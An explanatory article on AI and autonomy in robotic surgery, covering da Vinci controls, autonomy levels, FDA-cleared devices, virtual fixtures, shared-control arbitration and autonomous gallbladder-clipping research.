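# AI assistance in robotic surgery: surgeon control, fatigue, handover and skill

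## What do surgical robots do, and where does AI come in?

A surgical robot is a machine with computer-controlled motors that holds, positions or moves an instrument inside a patient's body. Most surgical robots do not operate by themselves. On the best known, the da Vinci systems made by the American company Intuitive, a surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table and moves two hand controls, and the robot's instruments copy the movements. Engineers call this teleoperation. A smaller group cuts bone or removes tissue along a path that software has planned from a scan, and some robots only hold the camera.

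Artificial intelligence (AI) is a more recent addition. In surgery the term mostly means machine learning, which is software that has learned its task from many examples, such as operation videos in which experts have outlined the organs. Robotics and AI are separate, though accounts of "AI surgery" often confuse them. For example, a robot can mill a bone without using machine learning, and AI software can simply outline an artery on the surgeon's screen, without moving anything.

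### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

Intuitive (2014) described the chain of control in a draft manual for the da Vinci Si, an older model. The basic controls have changed little since then, and Chao (2021) teaches the same ones to trainee surgeons at the University of California, San Francisco, in *Intro to daVinci Robotic Surgery Simulation*.

The hand controls work only while infrared sensors detect the surgeon's head in the viewer, which shows each eye a separate camera picture to give an impression of depth. The surgeon also has to "match grips" before the instruments will move. This means opening, closing or turning each hand control slightly to show that the movement is intended, then bringing its grip to the same angle as the instrument's jaws. Without this step, an instrument holding tissue might drop it when the control connects. Once the grips match, the instrument follows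 the hand.

Suppose the surgeon moves the right hand three centimeters to the left. The computer does two things to that movement before the robot's arm carries it out. One is motion scaling, which divides the distance by a fixed factor. The Si has settings of 3:1, 2:1 and 1.5:1. At the default of 3:1, the tip of the instrument travels one centimeter. The review *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* gives a ratio of up to 5:1, so the range probably differs between models. Scaling applies to changes of position but not to wrist rotation.

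The other is tremor filtering. Every hand shakes a little, and it shakes faster than it makes deliberate movements. A low-pass filter between the hand control and the instrument lets slow changes in the signal through and suppresses fast ones. On the da Vinci, according to *Robotic invasion of operation theatre*, the filter removes tremor above 6 hertz, or six shakes per second. Leaving aside the details of the control software, the two steps together come to this:

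instrument movement = filtered hand movement ÷ scaling factor

The filter matters because scaling alone would not be enough for the finest work. *Microsurgery Robots*, a review of robots for operations under the microscope, puts the average tremor of a surgeon holding an instrument at about 182 micrometers, while some microsurgery needs an accuracy of 25 micrometers. Three-to-one scaling would still leave a tremor of about 61 micrometers. Scaling and filtering are fixed arithmetic and don't involve AI, so they work the same way even if the surgeon is about to cut the wrong structure.

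Motors in the robot's arm then turn discs on the instrument's housing, and cables run from these discs down the shaft to a small jointed wrist at the tip. The arm pivots around a fixed point in the patient's body wall, which keeps the instrument from dragging on the incision. The surgeon sees the result in the viewer and corrects the next movement. For a long time, surgeons had to rely almost entirely on sight. *Rate of Orientation Change as a New Metric* (2017) describes an experiment on a research version of the da Vinci. The experiment copied the clinical machine's "fine" 3:1 setting and its lack of force feedback, so users could not feel how hard they were pulling. The newest model, da Vinci 5, has force feedback.

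The hand controls have limited room to move, and Chao warns that beginners' hands often hit the sides of the console. The clutch solves this, much like lifting a computer mouse off the desk to reposition it. Pressing a pedal disconnects both hand controls from their instruments, which stay in place while the surgeon moves their hands back to a comfortable position. To reconnect, the surgeon releases the pedal and matches grips. A small slider under the index finger does the same for one hand at a time. A different pedal switches both hand controls to the camera, and the surgeon brings the picture closer by pulling both hands toward the eyes.

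The link between the surgeon's hands and the instruments can also be interrupted. An emergency stop button freezes the instruments in their last position, with closed jaws remaining closed, and if staff at the patient's side move any of the arms, the surgeon loses control of every instrument. The da Vinci also makes a few movements that nobody directs by hand. On the Xi model, according to Intuitive's *da vinci xi system brochure*, the arms move into position automatically during set-up while a team member holds down a button. However, all these machines cut and sew only as the surgeon's hands move.

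### Robots that follow a plan

Bone-cutting robots follow a plan made before the operation. ROBODOC, which surgeons began to use for hip replacements in the early 1990s, milled the cavity for the implant along a path planned on a scan. Its present-day descendant is Think Surgical's TSolution One. Planning software designs the operation from a computed tomography (CT) scan of the patient. The surgeon checks the plan and then "registers" the anatomy by matching the patient's bone to the scan. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

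With a milling robot, the surgeon makes decisions before the movement instead of during it. A surgeon who is unsure at a da Vinci console can hold still, and the instrument holds still too, but a milling robot keeps cutting unless someone stops it.

Such machines appeared first in orthopedics because bone is rigid and keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, describes planning for soft tissue as an open problem, because organs are hard to model and hard to match to earlier images. The paper also distinguishes automatic from autonomous behavior. An automatic system behaves predictably, makes small adjustments and fails if conditions change too much, while an autonomous one can respond to a large change by making a new plan. Milling a fixed bone along an approved path is close to automatic.

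AESOP (Automated Endoscopic System for Optimal Positioning) differed from both designs. It held the endoscope, the camera that surgeons put into the body, and moved it on spoken commands, replacing the assistant who would otherwise hold it. It did not cut tissue. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identify it in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* as the first surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale, in 1993. It is no longer made.

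### Six levels of autonomy

Researchers compare these very different machines on a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), which Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in a 2017 editorial in the journal *Science Robotics* and modeled on the levels of automated driving. A technical report on medical equipment from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarizes, describes autonomy more exactly. It divides any action into four functions: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Lee and colleagues define each level by how the surgeon and robot divide these functions.

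| Level | The surgeon | The robot | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | does everything | is absent | conventional keyhole surgery |
| 1, robot assistance | controls every movement directly and continuously | steadies, scales or constrains the movement | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | selects a task and supplies the information for it | executes preprogrammed actions | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
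| 3, conditional autonomy | selects or revises a plan | proposes plans for this patient and executes the approved one | TSolution One |
| 4, high-level autonomy | approves the plan and supervises | selects the best plan, executes it and makes minor changes on the way | no cleared device |
| 5, full autonomy | may watch and intervene | plans and operates without prior approval | none |

The candidates for level 4 are laboratory prototypes such as SRT-H, which has carried out steps of a gallbladder removal on pig tissue ex vivo (outside a living body).

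Researchers apply the scale differently, even to largely the same machines. Attanasio and colleagues write that commercial robotic surgery is "still solidly resting at Level-0", while Lee and colleagues put 86% of the robots they examined at level 1. Attanasio and colleagues define level 0 as any robot whose motion the surgeon alone controls, without supports or constraints, and they describe the da Vinci as reproducing the surgeon's movements exactly. Lee and colleagues use level 0 to mean that there is no robot, and they already count teleoperation and tremor filtering as assistance. Their reading seems better, since an instrument that moves a third as far as the hand and leaves out the tremor is not copying the surgeon exactly. But it makes level 1 a very broad class that includes both a plain teleoperated arm and one that physically holds the surgeon back from a forbidden region.

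There is a similar disagreement about the higher levels. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on the future operating room, places bone milling at level 4, together with laser eye surgery, where the machine runs a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters. Lee and colleagues place bone milling at level 3. They classify robots by who settled the plan and reserve level 4 for those that select the plan themselves, whereas *Surgery 4.0* bases its classification on what the machine does while removing tissue.

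A level number means little without the name of whoever assigned it, and even the names of the levels vary. Most versions call Level 3 "conditional autonomy", but *Performance and Capability Assessment* calls it "supervised autonomy", a phrase many people use more broadly, for any robot that performs a task while a surgeon watches. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That claim is hard to reconcile with TSolution One.

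### What the FDA has cleared

With that caution, the review by Lee and colleagues is the best count available. They searched two FDA databases of clearance decisions from 2015 onward and a third database of device identifiers, most recently in December 2023. They identified 49 distinct robots from 37,981 records. They left out radiation and ultrasound machines, which need no incision, and navigation systems without moving parts.

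Of the 49 robots, they placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. The three at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplant. Fifteen of the 49 had first been cleared before 2015 and now had expanded functions; the other 34 were new. Only 19 of the 49 came with clinical test data, including all three at level 3 but just 13 of the 42 at level 1. The FDA cleared 44 of them through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

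One researcher screened the records and assessed the reports behind these figures, so no second reader checked doubtful judgments. Each robot received the level of its most advanced function. Senhance, a system for abdominal surgery, counts as level 2 because its camera control is automated, even though it does not perform surgery by itself.

Only two of the 49 robots in the review, Senhance and a positioning arm called Cirq, had machine-learning functions in their FDA documents, and these only helped with registration, camera control and measurement. The makers of three others advertised AI on their websites, but the robots' FDA summaries did not mention it. Lee and colleagues did not investigate why. Up to 2023, a robot's level of autonomy was a poor guide to whether it contained any AI. For TSolution One and AquaBeam, two of the most autonomous robots in the review, machine learning was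 not mentioned in either source.

Several notable machines have arrived since the review closed. The trade site Surgical Robotics Technology's *FDA Approved Surgical Robots* (2025), last updated that June, includes da Vinci 5, the prostate system HYDROS and the knee-replacement robot mBôs, all of which the FDA cleared after 2023. The site lists "AI-driven treatment planning" for HYDROS and AI-driven automation for mBôs. Those descriptions read like the makers' own. They are weak evidence of what the software does, given the three websites that advertised more than the FDA summaries contained.

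### Four kinds of assistance

What a robot's software does during an operation matters more to the surgeon than the robot's level of autonomy. The software can inform the surgeon, guide or limit a movement, move the camera, or carry out a task. Products of all four kinds were on the American market by mid-2025, but their use of machine learning varies widely.

Software that informs the surgeon changes what they see but does not interfere with their control of the instruments. It typically overlays markings on the live image, for instance to outline an organ or a safe zone for cutting. The maker of Senhance advertises automatic, real-time identification of anatomical structures and safety hazards. The da Vinci Si has a simpler, earlier kind of overlay, in which a colleague draws on a touchscreen and the line appears in the surgeon's view. Intuitive warned users not to rely on such marks to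 show where to cut, but an AI overlay of a safe zone has more or less that purpose.

There is still little evidence from operations on AI support. *Distinguishing artificial intelligence from robotic execution in total knee arthroplasty*, a 2026 review of knee replacement, found that most research on AI support during the operation was technical, small-scale or indirect, and that the few studies specific to the knee came mostly from single hospitals. In *Qualitative perspectives of early surgeon users* (2026), surgeons who were early users of da Vinci 5 described what they would like from its video-review function, Case Insights. One wished that AI would grade each portion of a procedure after the operation and suggest how to improve.

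Some surgical robots guide or limit movement directly. Stryker's Mako, a robot for joint replacement, combines a plan from a CT scan with resistance that the surgeon can feel while cutting bone. This kind of software boundary is usually called a virtual fixture. TMINI, a handheld tool from Think Surgical, automatically compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. The geometry comes from the plan, and neither function needs machine learning.

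Camera robots descend directly from AESOP, and most still move only on the surgeon's command. SOLOASSIST II responds to a joystick or voice commands, and FreeHand to head movements and foot pedals. Senhance goes further, with a camera that can follow the surgeon's eyes. Lee and colleagues count automated camera control among the few machine-learning functions that appear in FDA documents. A badly aimed camera can hide an instrument from view, but it does not cut anything, which may be why AI has advanced further in camera control than in cutting.

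Robots that carry out tasks include TSolution One and AquaBeam, the newer HYDROS, and ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles and whose maker advertises machine learning for recognizing and tracking them. On the level 2 and 3 machines that Lee and colleagues examined, the surgeon has to review the automated actions and decide which ones the robot executes. None of these products dissects or sews soft tissue in the abdomen by itself, which is the work surgeons mostly use the da Vinci for. Robots that do this work autonomously are still confined to laboratories.

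### What surgeons want and what they use

In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons from 19 countries. They began in March 2026 with participants in a course on stomach and esophagus surgery in Utrecht, who then passed the questionnaire on to their teams. Each surgeon saw pairs of still images from robotic removals of the esophagus, one plain and one with an AI overlay, and rated five functions from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

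Surgeons rated recognition of anatomy highest, with an average of 4.57, followed by detection of structures at risk (4.45). A vision–language model, which combines image recognition with text, scored 3.94, guidance on decisions 3.51, and recognition of the current step of the operation 3.36. Surgeons seem to want help with seeing more than help with deciding. All five functions only inform the surgeon, so the ratings don't show whether the same people would welcome a robot that moves on its own.

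Of the 53 respondents, 42 (79.2%) had never used an AI tool during an operation, and only one used such tools often. Yet 86.8% agreed that AI assistance could improve surgical performance, and 75.5% said they would be confident relying on a clinically validated tool. Answers on use and confidence did not differ significantly between novices and experts. Badaloni and colleagues suspect that use is low because the tools are unavailable or poorly integrated, which is plausible given how few robots in the FDA review contained any machine learning.

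The reported enthusiasm should be treated with more caution than the reported non-use. People who attend a course on new techniques are likely to favor new technology, and only 12 of the 53 usually operated with a robot. A still image also doesn't show whether an overlay flickers, lags or sits in the wrong place as the tissue moves. And 83% rated their own knowledge of surgical AI as average or worse, so many were judging something they knew little about. In *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*, a larger survey in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 70% of respondents picked research as an area where AI looked most promising in the near future, and only 35.6% picked the operation itself.

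## How can a robot and a surgeon share one movement?

In shared control, the surgeon and the robot influence the same movement at the same time, whereas an overlay only changes what the surgeon sees. The robot can push on the surgeon's hand, combine its own command with the surgeon's, or limit how fast the instrument approaches tissue.

In haptic shared control, the robot influences the surgeon by applying force to the surgeon's hand ("haptic" means related to touch). Van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues, in *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation*, adopt a definition in which the human and the guidance system both push on the same hand control, and the machine moves according to that control's position. A surgeon who holds the control still against the push therefore also holds the instrument still.

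### Walls and rails made of software

Virtual fixtures, such as the boundary that Mako enforces while the surgeon cuts bone, come in two forms. A forbidden-region fixture keeps the instrument out of a zone, such as the space around a nerve. A guidance fixture draws the instrument toward a path, such as the planned line of a cut, much as a ruler guides a pencil. If the instrument strays, the controller can push back on the surgeon's hand or cancel the command, as *A Force-Feedback Methodology for Teleoperated Suturing Task in Robotic-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* explains. According to Connolly, Ungi and colleagues (2025) in *Touching the tumor boundary*, Mako's fixture is a forbidden region that limits how deep the saw cuts, and Zimmer Biomet's ROSA One robot uses a virtual fixture to keep to a planned path in brain surgery.

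The push usually follows the law of a spring:

F = kd

In the equation F = kd, F is the force on the hand, k is the stiffness, and d is the distance the instrument has gone past the boundary. With a stiffness of 1 newton per millimeter (N/mm), an instrument 2 mm past the boundary meets 2 N of resistance, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object, and at 4 mm it meets 4 N. A spring wall resists the instrument only after it has crossed the boundary, so designers have to place the wall some distance in front of whatever it protects.

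A spring alone also tends to make the hand oscillate. Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, subtract a damping term, bv, which resists the movement in proportion to its speed, v. They built a guidance fixture, so d was the distance from a path instead of the depth behind a wall. Their spring was soft, at 0.08 N/mm. At the edge of the guidance zone, 15 mm from the path, it pulled with 1.2 N, the most that their small haptic device could produce.

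Twenty volunteers, whose experience of teleoperation ranged from none to advanced, tested the spring guidance. Each person steered a ring along a bent wire in a simulation of a da Vinci research arm, trying not to touch the wire. Without guidance, they touched it 31.9 times on average and took 96 seconds. With guidance, they touched it 20.9 times and took 75 seconds, and both differences were statistically significant. They also tended to feel more in control with the guidance, though that difference was not significant.

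A variant with a softer pull near the path and a stiffer one farther out resulted in 24.4 touches and a time of 84 seconds, neither significantly better than with no guidance. Varga and colleagues suggest that simple guidance may suit inexperienced operators better, but they compared each version only with no guidance, not with the other version, so the data don't establish this. They acknowledge that the flat monitor may also have exaggerated the benefit of both versions, since people who can't see depth have more reason to rely on touch.

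*Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019) tested a cylinder-shaped fixture that guides the tip of one instrument as the surgeon winds thread around the other to tie a knot. Surgeons completed two stable loops both with and without help. With the fixture, the tip's average distance from the cylinder fell by 33% where surgeons moved the hand controls gently and by 11% where they moved them less gently. The paper attributes this difference to a gentle hand leaving the fixture more room to act. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. The smaller distances don't show that the knots were better, since any working fixture should bring the tip closer to its own cylinder.

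Soft tissue is harder because it moves while the surgeon cuts. Connolly and colleagues built a forbidden region for breast cancer surgery, in which the surgeon removes a tumor and a thin layer of healthy tissue around it. An operator outlined the tumor on about 15 ultrasound images, and software joined the outlines into a solid shape. A needle in the tumor carried a position sensor, so the forbidden region could move with the tumor. The boundary had a 4 mm margin, enough for the accepted clinical margin of 2 mm plus the tracker's error of 1 to 2 mm.

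Two medical trainees, a radiologist and three trainees in engineering or computer science cut tumors out of wax models with and without this fixture. In the final round, two of the six left much less tumor behind when they had the fixture, and the other four did about the same either way. With the fixture, the average time rose from 9.8 to 13.9 minutes because people spent longer feeling around the boundary, and the share of the model they removed rose from 15.2% to 17.5%. In a patient, an incompletely removed tumor means another operation, so the four extra minutes would be worthwhile if a larger study confirmed the benefit.

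### Blending two commands

A spring acts on the surgeon's hand. Blending acts on the command after it has left the hand:

u = a·u_surgeon + (1 − a)·u_robot

Here u is the command the instrument receives, usually a velocity or a force, and a is the surgeon's share of control. The surgeon has full control when a = 1, and the robot does when a = 0. Some publications use the letter for the robot's share instead, including the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025).

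Arbitration is the rule that sets a. The simplest rule keeps a fixed for a whole phase of the task. Another switches control between the human and the robot at set points. A third divides the movement instead of mixing control, so that, for instance, the human positions the tool while the robot sets its angle. The most flexible rules adjust a continuously. Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that do this based on the robot's confidence about the person's goal, the distance to obstacles, or the force between human and robot. Fatigue is another possible input.

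Suppose the surgeon steers left at 10 mm/s while the robot's command is 10 mm/s to the right. With a = 0.7, the instrument moves left at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 mm/s. The surgeon gets the intended direction, but at less than half the speed. With a = 0.5 the instrument stands still, and with a = 0.3 it moves right at 4 mm/s.

The average of two safe commands can be dangerous. Suppose a blood vessel lies straight ahead of the instrument. The surgeon steers forward and to the left to avoid it, while the robot's command is forward and to the right. Either route would clear the vessel, but with a = 0.5 the sideways parts cancel out and the instrument heads straight for it.

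### When the robot has inferred the wrong goal

Blending helps only if the robot's command supports what the surgeon is trying to do, and the robot usually has to infer this from the surgeon's movements. *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) divides stitching into steps and assigns each a different kind of help. While the surgeon pulls the thread through with the left hand, the robot holds the right instrument steady above the tissue and aims it at the entry point for the next stitch. This is useful unless a vessel starts to bleed and the surgeon needs the right instrument there.

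Suppose the bleeding vessel lies to the left, the next stitch lies to the right, and the surgeon steers left at 10 mm/s. The software is 80% confident that the stitch is the goal, and its arbitration rule sets the robot's share equal to that confidence, which leaves the surgeon a share of a = 0.2. If the robot's own command is 10 mm/s to the right, the instrument moves at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 mm/s to the right, away from the bleeding. To stop it, the surgeon would have to steer left at 40 mm/s. If the software then corrected its inference and set a to 1, the instrument would lurch left at 40 mm/s.

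The rule in this example fails because it ignores the disagreement. If a surgeon keeps steering away from the inferred goal, that is evidence against it, and the robot's share of control should fall, preferably gradually. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) describes one way to use such evidence. The software stores several models of how a person might behave. During the task, it compares the system's actual movement with the movement each model predicts, and raises the probability of the models that fit. The robot then responds to the full range of possible behaviors, not just the most likely one.

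In simulation, the robot incurred a lower total penalty on its task with this method than when it relied only on the most likely model. No people took part, and the tasks were not surgical. The method also can't identify behavior that none of the stored models covers, which could well include a surgeon's reaction to sudden bleeding.

### Can a robot learn to share?

Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, had the robot learn how to contribute, rather than follow a hand-written arbitration rule. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and adjusts toward those that earn more reward. Their set-up has no *a*. It adds the human's force to the robot's, with each limited to 0.04 N along each axis, and the robot has to learn when and how hard to push.

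The whole task took place in simulation. The tip of an instrument had to follow a straight path, find a way around a rigid obstacle, rejoin the path and reach a goal. The robot trained with two kinds of stand-in for the human. One was a fixed controller that pulled like a damped spring toward a point moving along the path. The other was a second learning program that adapted together with the robot.

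Zhang and colleagues combined each stand-in with three learning methods. Two of these, MADDPG and rMAPPO, penalize collisions, so the robot can in principle accept a collision in exchange for faster progress. The third, which they call the epigraph method, makes avoiding the obstacle a constraint that the robot has to meet while it pursues the task.

They then froze the six resulting robot programs and let two people steer the tip with a haptic device. The paper does not describe either person as a surgeon. Each person completed five runs with each program, for a combined total of 60.

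| Learning method | Training partner | Runs that reached the goal | How often the forces opposed each other | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | fixed | 10 of 10 | 59% | 1.9% |
| MADDPG | learning | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0% |
| rMAPPO | fixed | 10 of 10 | 69% | 2.1% |
| rMAPPO | learning | 7 of 10 | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Epigraph | fixed | 10 of 10 | 26% | 0% |
| Epigraph | learning | 10 of 10 | 94% | 0% |

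Robots that had trained with a simulated partner that was also learning opposed real people almost all the time, presumably because the two programs had adapted to each other's habits, which people did not share. The simple spring was a better stand-in for a person, although nobody had fitted it to human behavior. Results from tests of shared control that use only simulated users, such as those by Ascencio Trejo and colleagues, may therefore not hold for real people.

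A run counted as successful if the tip came within 10 mm of the goal, even if it had passed through the obstacle on the way. Two programs with perfect success rates still spent about 2% of the time in collision, which in a patient could mean an injury. Only the epigraph method combined full success with no collisions. It was also the most cautious. With a learning partner in simulation, it stayed within 10 mm of the planned path only 3% of the time, compared with 61% for rMAPPO.

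A test with two people can show that such a system works, but not how well it would suit surgeons in general. The same two people had also supplied the movements that Zhang and colleagues used to tune the device. The device could not measure hand force, so the researchers calculated it from position and speed. They also note that their collision rates are observations, not formal guarantees of safety.

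### A speed limit that tightens near tissue

A control barrier function is a way to get such a guarantee, at least on paper. It measures how far the instrument is from a forbidden zone, and the controller limits how quickly that measure may fall. In the simplest form:

approach speed ≤ g × remaining distance

With g = 2 per second, an instrument 4 mm from the tissue may approach at up to 8 mm/s. At 1 mm the limit is 2 mm/s, and at the boundary it is zero. If the surgeon pushes forward as fast as the rule permits, the remaining distance halves about every 0.35 seconds, so 0.54 mm of the original 4 mm is left after one second. In theory the instrument never reaches the boundary, whereas a spring wall acts only after the instrument has crossed it.

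The rule limits only the speed toward the tissue, and a surgeon who stays below the limit notices no change. If the surgeon commands 10 mm/s toward the tissue and 5 mm/s along it at a distance of 4 mm, the robot reduces the speed toward the tissue to 8 mm/s and leaves the speed along it at 5 mm/s.

*Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (Marinho, Adorno and colleagues, 2018) presents a closely related rule for operations through the nose. In these operations, surgeons use instruments 3 to 4 mm thick and 100 to 300 mm long and see only the area near the tips, so the shafts can collide out of view. Many earlier systems applied their constraints only at the boundary, which could make the robot jerk. Another earlier system slowed all movement near an obstacle, including harmless sideways movement. The new rule avoids both problems. On a pair of real robot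 arms, it kept the instruments from colliding with each other or with a 3D-printed model of a head, and it also worked while an operator cut a flexible membrane by teleoperation.

Marinho and colleagues extended the rule to moving obstacles whose speed the software can track or estimate. The rule then limits how fast the instrument and tissue approach each other. Suppose tissue is rising toward the instrument at 3 mm/s, with 1 mm left between them, and the limit at that distance is 2 mm/s. If the limit is strict, the robot has to back the instrument away at 1 mm/s or more, even if the surgeon's hand is still.

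The guarantee holds only if the software's model of the situation is right and some permissible movement exists. An instrument with tissue closing in from both sides may have no permissible movement.

### Should the surgeon be able to push through?

A surgeon can usually push through a virtual wall that resists like a spring. The device that Connolly and colleagues used could push back with at most 3.3 N. Limits inside the robot's controller can't be overpowered this way, because the instrument doesn't carry out a forbidden command however hard the surgeon pushes. *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools* describes another kind of firm limit in the NAVIO, a handheld bone-cutting tool from Smith & Nephew. When the tip crosses the boundary, the surgeon can still move the tool, but its rotating burr slows or stops so that it no longer cuts.

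The argument for letting the surgeon override the robot's help is that the surgeon may have information the software lacks. Software that has mapped an artery may not detect that the artery is bleeding or that the surgeon has changed the plan. In a review of earlier work, Varga and colleagues describe the human's authority to override as part of haptic shared control.

Firm limits make sense where the surgeon can't judge the danger or can't react in time. Marinho and colleagues argue that a collision somewhere along a hidden shaft is hard to convey through force on the hand, and that it is safer for the robot to avoid such collisions by itself. Firm limits also make sense for a slip of the hand, which may be too strong for a spring to stop and too quick for the surgeon to correct.

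Both arguments become weaker if the boundary is in the wrong place. Suppose software has drawn a forbidden zone around an artery, and the tissue then slides 5 mm to the left, moving the artery but not the zone. A small vessel starts bleeding 3 mm inside the old zone. With a spring of 1 N/mm, the surgeon can reach it by pushing with 3 N. With a firm limit, the instrument stops 3 mm short, and the surgeon has to find out how to switch the limit off while the patient bleeds. The artery may also now lie outside the zone, where neither kind of fixture resists a cut into it.

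Small errors of this kind are hard to avoid even on bone. For *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020), researchers cut four skulls along a planned line, two of them with a fixture built from a scan. The cuts made with the fixture still had errors because the scan did not line up perfectly with the skull and the equipment bent slightly. In soft tissue, Connolly and colleagues' needle can follow a tumor that moves as a whole, but their method assumes the tumor hardly changes shape.

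Van Oosterhout and colleagues measured the effect of misplaced guidance in remote maintenance. In a simulation, 14 people inserted a welding tool into a tight-fitting tube. The guidance was either accurate or off by 7.5 or 17.5 mm, too high or too low. The researchers had warned participants about possible inaccuracies, but the camera showed the scene only from above, so nobody could see a vertical error. With a stiffness of 0.3 N/mm, the 17.5 mm error produced a pull of about 5 N away from the correct position.

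With good force feedback, the insertion itself took 5.1 seconds without guidance, 3.0 seconds with accurate guidance and 10.2 seconds with guidance that was 17.5 mm too low. Over the whole task, though, misplaced guidance was sometimes faster than none. The average times for all phases add up to 15.8 seconds without guidance and between 11.8 and 14.2 seconds with the other three guidance errors.

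Better force feedback did not help people detect or cope with the errors. Van Oosterhout and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to distinguish the guidance from contact with the tube, since the hand feels both at once. In a pilot study, several people had rested the weight of their arm on the guidance. These results weaken the case for help that the surgeon can overpower, because a surgeon will push through a boundary only after recognizing that it is wrong. But the error was invisible in this task, and a surgeon with a clear view of the tissue might do better.

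Firm limits work best in bone, where the boundary doesn't move and the tool can stop cutting when it gets there. In soft tissue, resistance that the surgeon can overcome is safer, with the boundary shown on the screen so that the surgeon can check it against the anatomy. If soft tissue does need a firm limit, for example to protect it from a hidden instrument shaft, the surgeon needs a quick and deliberate way to release it.

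## How much of an operation can a robot do by itself?

In shared control, the surgeon's hand takes part in every movement. Under supervised autonomy, the robot moves by itself while the surgeon watches and can take over. By September 2026, research robots had clipped and cut the tubes leading to the gallbladder in dead pigs and removed the appendix from live rabbits. People had prepared the scene beforehand in both cases. Another robot had steered the camera throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs.

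### From written rules to copied movements

The best known early experiments used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to join two ends of small bowel, an operation called anastomosis. STAR did this in living animals, as Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. A surgeon supervised, and the robot used a specialized suturing tool. According to the news article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an enhanced endoscope located near-infrared markers on the tissue and measured its surface in three dimensions, software planned the stitches, and rules hand-written by engineers determined which action came next.

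The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that robots matched or surpassed experts in precision and consistency in early experiments on soft-tissue anastomosis. However, Hari, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *STITCH 2.0* that one such system, STAR, relied on industrial robot arms and tracking markers that operating rooms don't have.

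*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did without both the markers and the handwritten rules. Its software runs on a research version of the da Vinci robot and uses imitation learning, so it learns to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. The work is split between two programs, which roboticists call policies because each one turns what the cameras show into an action.

Every three seconds, the high-level policy uses the five most recent endoscope images to generate the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube", and a possible correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". It also flags whether a correction is needed. If so, the low-level policy receives the correction. Otherwise, it receives the task. The low-level policy uses this instruction, along with images from the endoscope and two small cameras on the instruments, to generate about two seconds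 of movement.

For example, if the clip applier slides past the tube, the flag switches on and the low-level policy moves the instrument back instead of trying to place the clip. Once the pictures show the instrument in a good position, the flag switches off and clipping resumes.

Because the instructions are in words, a person can give them too. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* quotes "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example of a spoken correction. Speaking a correction is less direct than taking over the hand controls, because the low-level policy still has to turn the words into the right movement.

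### One phase, on dead tissue

The training data came from 34 ex vivo pig gallbladders. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how two research assistants without clinical backgrounds, trained by a surgical resident, recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours of data. To get this many demonstrations from 34 organs, they repeated each movement with clips that did not lock and scissors that did not close fully, and clipped or cut the tissue only in the last repetition. They deliberately began some recordings with a mistake, such as a badly placed instrument, and then showed how to recover.

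All of these demonstrations belong to one phase of the operation. Before that phase starts, a person dissects the tissue around the gallbladder until the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery are clearly visible. The robot then grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on one of these tubes and cuts it, and does the same with the other. After every clip or cut, the instrument returns to its starting position. Eight of the 17 tasks that Hansen and colleagues count are these returns. The tasks don't include freeing the gallbladder from the liver, which completes the removal.

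SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy chose the right next task 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right correction only 70% of the time, but a poor choice probably did little harm because a new instruction followed three seconds later. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon and moved less overall, but it was about 41% slower.

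SRT-H made its movements without human intervention, but it paused for people to load new clips and to swap the clip applier for scissors. ZME Science should not have listed tool-switching among the steps the robot completed, and the phrase "a full operation" is also wrong.

The tissue was also easier than a patient's would be. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs from their data because the artery branched or crossed the duct, and a surgeon can't exclude a patient for that reason. The organs were also dead, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the robot coping with red dye in place of blood, which tests whether it can handle a change in appearance but not whether it can handle bleeding.

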